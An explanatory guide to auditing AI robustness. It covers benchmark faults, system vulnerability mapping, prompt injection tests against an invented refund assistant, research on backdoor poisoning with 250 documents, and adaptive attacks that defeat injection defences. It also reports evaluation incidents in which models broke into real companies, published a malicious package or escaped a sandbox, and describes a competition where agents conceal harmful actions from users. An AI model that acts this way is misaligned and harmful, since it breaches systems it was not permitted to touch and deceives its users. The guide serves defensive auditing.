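The first row covers the drops for models A and B. Under the draft, a tester considers a system robust if its drop is below a limit set before the assessment. This rule alone would pass a system whose accuracy fell from 50% to 49%, so an auditor should also require a minimum accuracy.

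A drop in performance can also be caused by something other than the condition under test. The draft allows testers to compare data from normal conditions with separately collected data from abnormal conditions, as long as the condition under test is the main difference between them. If the clear photographs come from motorways and the foggy ones from mountain roads, the drop measures the effect of the roads as well as the fog. Pairs of images that differ only in the fog avoid this problem, but it's difficult to photograph the same scene twice with nothing else changed, so testers usually simulate the fog.

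Targeted tests suit conditions that somebody understands well enough to write down. For a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, one of the draft's examples adds a random web address to the end of the text and checks that the answer stays the same. Another adds a positive phrase and checks that the program's confidence in a positive verdict doesn't fall by more than a set amount. The web-address test is easy to run because it only compares two outputs, so nobody needs to know the right answer. However, a program that gives the same wrong answer both times still passes.

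Reliability engineering is meant for rare failures. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million random trials without a failure to support a claim of no more than one failure in a million. Multi-level splitting needs far fewer trials. The tester generates random changes, keeps the tenth that bring the model closest to an error, generates more changes around those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach actual errors, the estimated probability is one tenth to the sixth power, or one in a million. According to the draft, such methods can't guarantee that no failure exists, unlike some mathematical proofs. They can produce examples of failures for engineers to study.

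The draft also places measures of uncertainty in this family, including entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. It treats low entropy as a sign of robustness, but a model can be confident and wrong, so an auditor should check calibration before accepting low entropy as evidence.

Separability and curvature measures are harder to interpret. A curvature measure assumes that if a model's outputs form a gently bending surface, small changes to the input will have little effect. The draft advises using both kinds of measure only to compare models. A developer may report that version 4.1 has lower curvature than version 4.0, but an auditor can't tell from that whether 4.1 reads 90% of signs in fog.

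### A test for a false-report detector

AESIA's guide to robustness contains a worked example of a targeted test, for a system that classifies reports or complaints as true or false. The designers worry that particular words might tip the classification. Mistaking a true report for a false one is the more serious error, since nobody would then deal with the complaint properly. The test has four steps:

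1. Select equal numbers of true and false reports from the data set aside for checking the system.
2. Prepare a broad list of Spanish words.
3. Make new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words, using the list.
4. Compare the system's response to each new version with its response to the original.

Each new version of a 200-word report would contain ten changes. A natural summary of the results is the flip rate, the share of new versions classified differently from the original. The example doesn't specify a pass mark, though the guide says elsewhere that developers should document minimum acceptable values. Without one, the test can measure how sensitive the system is but can't show whether it is robust enough.

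An auditor should calculate the flip rate separately for true and false reports. Suppose the changes flip 10% of the versions of true reports and 2% of those of false ones. The average is 6% in the balanced test, but the overall rate would be 9.6% if 95% of the reports in use are true. Nearly all of those flips would be of true reports, which is the more serious kind of error.

The test is also poorly suited to finding the trigger words that worry the designers. Suppose the system classifies a report as false solely because it contains the word "insurance". Randomly changing 5% of the words replaces "insurance" in about one version in twenty, so the flip rate for that report would be around 5%, which looks low even though the whole decision depends on one word. The test is even less likely to insert a trigger word into a report that lacks one. If the list has 20,000 words, ten random choices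 will include a given word about once in 2,000 versions. Deliberately replacing and inserting suspected words would test for them more directly.

Random replacement may also cause some correct flips, because removing "not" from a sentence can reverse the report's meaning. Most of the other new versions will read like nonsense, whereas real reports vary through spelling mistakes, dialect and translation. A low flip rate is therefore evidence of stability under random word changes, but only weak evidence of stability under the variations in real reports.

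The guide's annex of robustness metrics has a similar gap. Many of the metrics it lists, such as balanced accuracy and the F1 score, are ordinary measures of how often a classifier is right. They are evidence of robustness only if the developer calculates them under changed conditions, so an auditor who finds a high F1 score under the heading "robustness" should ask which data it came from.

### Faulty test items

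Even a suitable measure gives a misleading result if the test items are wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits a widely used programming benchmark that contains 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three experts check each candidate problem, so the items had already been reviewed more than most.

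The auditors selected 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other faults.

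The auditors chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of the 500. The sample also left out the problems that o3 solved, where the auditors would have found most of the tests that accept wrong repairs.

OpenAI also found signs of data leakage. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions, so each had seen some of the material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected real improvements in programming.

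SWE-bench Verified measures capability, but the same faults would distort a robustness test built from it. Suppose a tester rewords the problem descriptions and measures the drop in score. If the model has memorised repairs and recognises the problems only by their original wording, the drop will be large even if rewording doesn't affect its programming skill. If it still recognises the reworded problems, the drop will be small because the model is recalling repairs rather than working them out. For the sign reader, the auditor should examine the 86 errors by hand to see whether any come from wrong labels. The auditor should also check a sample of the 914 answers marked correct, because correcting labels only among the errors could raise the score but never lower it.

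Bean and colleagues' review shows that doubts about test items extend well beyond one benchmark. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In 27.0%, the developers had chosen at least some of their test items because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. A robustness test can have the same defect if all its foggy photographs come from one stretch of road that was easy to photograph.

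The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out many tests that companies build for themselves. Second reviewers checked 46 of the articles and agreed with the first reviewers only moderately well. A benchmark may be sound even without published evidence of its validity, but a developer who relies on such a benchmark should be able to explain why its tasks represent the conditions in the claim. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define what they are measuring, analyse the errors and include reworded versions of questions, since language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

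### Tuning a system to the metric

A metric can become less informative once developers start working to improve it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Luz de Araujo, 2024) uses the term specification overfitting for cases where a system improves on a chosen metric but gets worse at its main task or at meeting other requirements. In an extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust to changes in its input, but it is useless as a classifier. The false-report detector could achieve a flip rate of zero by calling every report true.

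Usually the effect is harder to spot. Suppose the sign reader's developers train it on thousands of images from the same fog simulator that they use for testing. Its score in simulated fog rises from 91% to 97%, but its score in real fog stays at 84%, because the system has learned how the simulator blurs edges. The developers may not have been dishonest. AESIA's guide tells them to return to an earlier stage and repeat the process until the system reaches its robustness goal, which is normal engineering. But if they use the same test images every time, each round fits the system more closely to those images, and the final score will probably be too high.

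Luz de Araujo's survey checked whether researchers guard against this in 74 frequently cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that proposed or tried to improve such metrics, 44 of them on robustness. Of the 74 papers, 26 included no analysis that could have revealed specification overfitting. Another 46 included a partial analysis, usually by reporting more than one metric, and only two examined both the other metrics and the main task in depth. These figures don't show how often specification overfitting occurred.

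An auditor can check whether the developers have tuned the system to the metric by changing the test in ways they didn't prepare for. If they trained the sign reader on simulated fog, the auditor can use real fog or a different simulator, and also measure accuracy in clear weather and on each type of sign. A large gap between the results on familiar and unfamiliar tests suggests that they have. The auditor has to keep the unfamiliar images secret, because once the developers have used them to improve the system, the auditor will need new ones.

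Unfamiliar tests can also be too harsh. Some researchers quoted by Luz de Araujo argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because the model gets no prior knowledge of a corruption even if it encounters the same one repeatedly. For example, a camera system used in fog every winter could reasonably adapt to it. If the product adapts in use, the auditor should let it adapt in the test, then measure its accuracy on foggy images it did not use to adapt.

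## How does vulnerability testing find weak points in the whole system?

A sign reader with excellent test scores can still fail if somebody can install altered software through the camera unit's update channel, or if a damaged image file crashes the program that decodes pictures. Both faults are outside the classifier, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal them. A vulnerability tester therefore maps the parts of the whole system, matches each part to known kinds of weakness, tests for those weaknesses, confirms and rates the findings, and retests after repairs.

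### Mapping the system

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, sorts the tests in its AI Testing Guide into four layers for the application, model, infrastructure and data. The US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks whether testers have covered every part from the sensor to the operating environment, first separately and then together. The combined tests are meant to catch failures in how the parts interact. Suppose the sign reader's decoder returns a black picture whenever it can't open a file, and the classifier names a sign for every picture it receives. The system could then report a speed limit when the file was damaged.

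Systems built on language models usually have more connections to map. Take an invented example, an online shop's assistant that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds of up to £200. A first map might look like this:

| Part | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | An outside company | A new version behaves differently |
| Incoming emails | Anyone | An email contains instructions to the model |
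| Folder of shop policies | Shop staff | Somebody inserts a false refund rule |
| Software libraries | Outside developers | An old version has a known security hole |
| Refund tool | The shop | The assistant can refund any order, not just the sender's |
| Handover to human staff | The shop | Nobody receives urgent cases at night |

The tester also traces the paths between the parts. A stranger's email reaches the model, and the model can use the refund tool, so the stranger has an indirect route to the shop's money. How much they could take depends on the tool's access rights.

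Much of the system that the tester maps is outside the developer's control. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) observe that developers often use ready-trained models and outside data because training from scratch is expensive. Each of these models and datasets needs its own entry in the tester's map, and the supplier's records may be the only information about how it was made.

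### Matching the parts to catalogues

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, run by the American non-profit MITRE. One relevant entry for the sign reader covers physical countermeasures. The copy kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about threats, mentions laser pointers aimed at sensors and patterns printed on stickers. The catalogue also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in a research setting. A tester with little time could reasonably try the techniques that attackers have already used before turning to these.

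*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases, and that one project with industry helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of AI agents (systems that take actions on their own). Because ATLAS changes so quickly, testers should record which version they used.

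For applications built on language models, OWASP (2026) publishes a shorter list of ten risks, which it updated in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the first three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The shop's assistant has excessive agency if it can refund any order.

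The ranking is partly a matter of opinion. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account, explains that a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents count for the rest. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because the risk is smaller or because nobody noticed the attacks. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Testers should use the list to check that they haven't forgotten a risk, and use the map of the actual system to decide the order of work.

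Catalogues can also miss the way attackers combine techniques. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic compared 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity with ATT&CK, MITRE's older, general catalogue of cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes AI-assisted attackers dangerous, including their use of AI to link many stages of an attack. The individual weaknesses are often familiar, however. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a series of attacks in which AI agents exploited no new kind of weakness but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Working through a catalogue is therefore still worthwhile, but the tester should also try sequences of entries along the paths on the map.

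### What counts as evidence of each weakness

In prompt injection, text from the user or from a document that the system opens changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. To test the shop's assistant, the tester sends emails containing instructions to issue refunds that the shop doesn't owe. The injection has worked if the refund log shows a refund for one of these emails but none for a similar email without the instruction.

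Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's advice to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can then do. The tester should check those limits separately by sending an improper request directly to the refund tool, as if the injection in the email had already worked. If the tool checks the order and the amount itself, a successful injection may do little harm.

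A model leaks training data when outsiders can learn about the records it was trained on. This differs from the data leakage that inflates test scores. OWASP's testing guide has separate test cases for membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and inversion (reconstructing the data from the model). To test for membership inference, the tester needs a comparison group of records that were not in the training data. If the tester guesses which of 200 records were in the training data, and half of them were, 150 correct guesses are strong evidence of leakage, but 104 could easily be luck. Leakage of training data is mainly a privacy problem, but it belongs in a robustness audit if the claim being audited includes keeping data confidential under hostile use.

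Model extraction is copying a model by sending it many queries and training a substitute on the answers. This threatens robustness because an attacker can practise on the copy without limits or monitoring. Shared mistakes on new inputs are better evidence of a successful copy than overall agreement, because two unrelated models that are each 95% accurate will agree at least 90% of the time but are less likely to make the same mistakes. The tester should also report how many queries the copy took and whether a quota or alarm interrupted the work.

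Unsafe dependencies are outside components with known flaws or harmful contents. They can be libraries, datasets, pretrained models or adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour). The tester lists every component and its version, then compares the list with public databases of vulnerabilities. A match shows a possible weakness, so the tester then checks whether the system uses the faulty part. The tester also compares each file's hash with the one its publisher gives. A mismatch suggests that the file was corrupted or altered, but a file with the correct hash can still be unsafe if the publisher released a harmful one.

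### How few documents can poison a model

Data poisoning means inserting harmful examples into the data a model learns from. Attackers can use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text.

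In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

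The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To detect the gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. If perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

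Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

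The main experiment covered only one narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is much simpler than approving refunds for a particular customer. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

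Even so, poisoning is hard to find because so few documents are poisoned. If the largest model's training text came from 260 million documents, a random check of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. Ordinary tests of the model are also unlikely to reveal the poisoning, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If a tester suspects a particular trigger, it would be good evidence of poisoning if the model's behaviour changed when the trigger was present but not when a similar phrase replaced it. Without a suspected trigger, the tester can still examine who can add or alter training data, and whether anyone would notice a change.

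### Fuzzing and fault injection

Failures caused by malformed input are often easier to find because a computer can do most of the searching. In fuzzing, a program feeds large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to a system. It typically starts with valid inputs and alters them at random, then records any crash, freeze or excessive use of memory. For the sign reader, it might cut image files short or set an image's stated width to zero. The tester saves each input that causes a failure, reduces it to the smallest version that still causes it, and gives it to the engineers as evidence.

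A program can easily detect crashes, but not wrong answers. If random changes have made a picture unreadable, there is no right answer to check the system's response against, so the tester has to supply a rule, such as "report no reading if the file is incomplete". The black picture that the classifier reads as a speed limit would break this rule without causing a crash, so a tester who looked only for crashes would miss it.

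Fault injection means deliberately breaking a component to see how the rest of the system responds. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to use it, along with negative testing, which covers incorrect or harmful inputs. For the sign reader, a tester might freeze the camera so that it keeps sending the last picture. Because that picture is clear, the classifier keeps reporting a limit of 50 with high confidence even after the car enters a 30 zone. A sensible fallback would check that the pictures are changing and warn the driver if they aren't. For the shop's assistant, the tester might disconnect the order database and see whether the assistant passes the customer to a person or makes up a delivery date.

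Testing one fault at a time leaves out combinations. If each of the six parts on the assistant's map can fail in five ways, there are 30 single faults but 375 pairs of faults in different parts. Most testers won't try every pair, so they should start with those that could share a cause. For example, a power cut might disable both the database and the alarm that reports database failures.

### Confirming, rating and repairing

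A suspected weakness can be a false alarm. If the assistant writes "I have refunded your order" but the payment log is empty, the injection changed the reply but not the payment. That is still a fault, but probably a less serious one. The tester should also repeat the test, because language models can respond differently to the same input. An injection that works in 3 of 20 attempts is a real weakness, since an attacker can send 20 emails.

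Testers then rate the severity of each weakness so that engineers know what to repair first. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a weakness from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) points out that version 3.1, which is still widely used, has no built-in way to describe some weaknesses of language-model services, such as a flood of requests that runs up costs or an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls. Version 4.0 suits these services better.

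Different scoring methods can also give the same attack different ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated attacks with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's Risk Rating, which also accounts for how skilled an attacker must be. One attack was "medium" under CVSS and "low" under OWASP's method. Skill may matter less now that attackers can get help from language models, which is a reason to give it little weight. An auditor should ask for the reasoning behind a score, especially the assumed damage, because the same prompt injection is a much more serious problem in an assistant that can spend money than in one that only answers questions.

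Developers also should not wait for an official score before acting. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) cites research indicating that about half of real-world exploits occur before anyone has published a CVSS score for the weakness.

After the repair, the tester repeats the original test and tries variations. If the engineers block only emails containing the exact sentence from the test, the same instruction in French may still work. The tester also reruns some ordinary tasks, because a filter that blocks every email containing "refund" would stop the attack but also block legitimate emails about refunds.

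### The test environment

Testers often remove safeguards to see what a system can do, so a fault in the test environment can be more dangerous than the same fault in the product. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

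The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment, the machines were connected.

In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

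The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. This is the company's own account, published while it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Testers should therefore include the test environment in their map of the system. Before testing begins, they should try to reach an outside server from inside the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the internet connections and monitoring the runs as they happened could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. Monitoring is necessary even when the connections appear to be closed, because a check for open connections can miss other ways out. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously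 unknown software flaw.

A faulty test environment can also spoil the results. A model that attacks a real company isn't solving the exercise, so its score no longer measures what the testers intended. To test the shop's assistant, the tester would want a dummy payment system that behaves like the real one. If the dummy accepts refunds that the real system would reject, the results will exaggerate the danger. If someone connects the real system by mistake, the shop will lose real money on any refunds the assistant issues during the test.

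### What a clean scan proves

A test that finds nothing means only that the system showed none of the weaknesses the tester searched for, at the depth of the search. One limit is the version of the catalogue the tester used. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page from the security company Vectra AI, counts 66 techniques in ATLAS in October 2025 and 84 in November, so a scan that covered the whole catalogue in October would have been incomplete a month later.

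The depth of vulnerability testing depends on the number and variety of attempts, and on the tester's skill and access. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard offers one way to describe the depth required, using levels of assurance. It recommends at least level 2 for most systems in use and reserves level 3 for systems that need protection against sophisticated attacks, such as critical infrastructure.

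If 300 randomly chosen variations of a prompt injection all fail, then by the rule of three, the success rate for variations of that kind is probably no more than about 1%. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes approach, a case that adversarial testing covers.

A useful report of a clean scan states these limits. For the shop's assistant, it might read:

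> We tested version 2.3 with black-box access, using the August 2026 OWASP list and a dummy payment system. We made 300 prompt injection attempts in English and found no improper refunds. We did not test other languages, the language model's training data or the handover to staff at night.

An email in French might therefore still succeed. If the shop later allows the assistant to change delivery addresses, the tester will need to add the new tool to the map and test every path that leads to it.

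## How does adversarial testing measure resistance to an opponent?

The 300 prompt injections in the shop assistant's clean scan were variations the tester had prepared in advance. In an adversarial test, the tester reads each refusal and tries something different, as a real attacker would.

### The threat model

For the two invented systems, the threat model might look like this:

| Assumption | Sign reader | Shop assistant |
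|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the system miss a stop sign | Obtain a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| Knowledge | Has bought the same camera unit but doesn't know the model's parameters | Has read the public refund policy but not the assistant's instructions |
| Access | Can cover up to a tenth of a sign with stickers | Can send emails and read the replies |
| Resources | 500 sticker designs | 1,000 emails, and a language model to write them |

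Changing any test condition can change the result. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A developer could truthfully call the same model highly robust or easy to attack, depending on which setting it reported.

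Resistance also depends on the attacker's route, so testing only one route can miss a more successful one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to make AI agents break their own rules, with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time. The gap appeared in all three categories of violation that participants attacked by both routes, so the mix of categories can't explain it.

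### The worst case and robust accuracy

Adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss across inputs. For each input x, the worst-case loss is the maximum of L(y, f(x + δ)) over all δ in Δ(x), the set of changes allowed under the threat model.

Suppose the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst-case loss is then 1 if even one allowed change makes the system wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which it is 0:

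robust accuracy = 1 − average worst-case loss

An input that the system already gets wrong counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy.

A small linear classifier shows how this works. It calculates a score from three features of an image and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive:

score = 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 0.25x₃

The attacker may change each feature by at most e. The score falls the most when the attacker reduces x₁ by e, raises x₂ by e and reduces x₃ by e. These changes lower the score by 0.5e, 0.25e and 0.25e respectively, for a total of e. A stop sign with a score of 0.3 has a margin, or distance from the boundary, of 0.3, so the answer can flip only if e is at least 0.3.

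Suppose the classifier gets nine of ten test images right, with margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Ordinary accuracy is 90%. If e is 0.2, the attacker can flip the first three, so robust accuracy is 60%. If e is 0.4, the attacker can flip the first five, so it is 40%. Robust accuracy therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the allowed change.

Random changes do much less damage. Suppose e is 0.4 and a tester moves each feature up or down by 0.4 at random. Only one of the eight possible combinations lowers the score by more than 0.3, so the image with a margin of 0.3 keeps its label seven times out of eight. An attacker who knows the weights can pick that one combination and change the label every time.

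The difference grows with the number of features. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the weights are equal in size and their absolute values add up to 1, the worst change still moves the score by e. In a random change, the increases and decreases mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by e divided by the square root of 3,072, or about e/55. This is why a classifier can work despite visible random noise and still fail after a deliberately chosen change too faint for a person to notice.

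### Attacks and certificates

Simple arithmetic gives the worst change for a linear classifier. For a large neural network, an exact answer usually takes far too much computation, so testers search for a damaging change instead. With white-box access, they can use the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the formula for a common iterative attack:

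xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, J is the loss, ∇ₓ J is its gradient and α is the size of each step. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, up or down. If a step takes a pixel outside the allowed range, the clip function moves it back to the edge. Most of the paper's white-box experiments used 20 steps, each 0.15 times the maximum change. Seven steps are enough to reach the edge of the range from the original image, and the rest let the search change direction.

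For the linear classifier, the first step points in the best direction because the weights never change. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way and the search can get stuck. An attack that flips an answer proves a failure, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists, because the search may have missed it. The share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

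A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a mathematical proof that no allowed change can flip the answer for a particular input. One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take under any allowed change, layer by layer. If the right category's lowest possible score is still above every other category's highest, the answer is safe. The ranges are often too wide, however. If two intermediate values always rise and fall together, their difference barely changes, but the calculation treats them as independent and allows for a large difference. Some inputs that no attacker could flip will therefore fail to get a certificate:

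certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One network on the public leaderboard RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on the test images must lie between the two. However, it gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right, which is too few for most uses. The network dates from 2020, and later certified networks may do better.

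A certificate also applies only to the changes in its threat model. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that adding sunglasses to a face is a different test from slightly distorting the pixels. Likewise, a proof that the sign reader withstands tiny changes to every pixel wouldn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot.

### Standard attack suites

Developers who test their own defences may choose weak attacks or run them badly. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, warns that such errors often lead to overestimates of robustness. The leaderboard therefore tests every model with the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack. The suite combines white-box and black-box attacks, so a model that resists one attack is still tested against the others.

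The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. These are some of the results as of April 2026:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy under any known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
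| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The first model classifies nearly 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but none under attack. Much of the improvement since then comes from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. An attacker can still defeat the top-ranked model on about a quarter of the pictures. The problem is harder with more categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100, the best model in RobustBench's ranking has a robust accuracy of at most 42.66%.

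The last three rows show the limits of a standard suite. MeanSparse would rank first if nobody had tried attacks better suited to it. Evaluators lowered Stable Neural ODE's accuracy by a further 7 points using pictures altered to fool the simpler model from which its developers had built it. k-Winners-Take-All lost more than half its accuracy, largely through repeated runs of an attack that doesn't use gradients. A defence can stop attackers from using gradients to find changes that fool a model, yet leave the model vulnerable to those changes.

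RobustBench acknowledges the value of attacks tailored to each defence, but points out that they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. It therefore restricts which kinds of model can enter and accepts outside evaluations that find lower robustness. Similarly, an auditor can reject a robustness claim if the system does poorly against a standard suite of attacks, but should try a tailored attack before accepting the claim if it does well.

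### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to get around a particular defence. The best evidence that such attacks matter for language models comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but with adaptive attacks the rate was above 90% for most of them.

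The original tests generally used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed list and 96% under an adaptive attack. For two defences that rely on extra text in the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. Four others used a separate program to detect attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

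Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker, but isn't always necessary. MELON, another of the 12, runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it tries to take the same actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check, and 95% of the time when the researchers provided full details. Keeping the design secret may give some protection, but the auditor should still test what happens if attackers learn it.

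Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so these success rates don't show how often a casual attacker would get through. They also used different tests for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their main conclusion is that failing to break a defence, however hard testers try, can't prove that it is robust.

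### A competition against 13 models

In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker. Human red teamers are especially valuable for language models, because attackers can phrase an attack in endless ways and automated searches cover only some of them. On a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, people succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours people, since it pits the combined efforts of over 500 competition participants against a single automated method.

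*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest recent adversarial testing exercises, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents using tools such as email, 15 involved programming, and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names to reduce bias.

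In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. The attacker knew the preceding conversation and the exact harmful action to aim for. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an important email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

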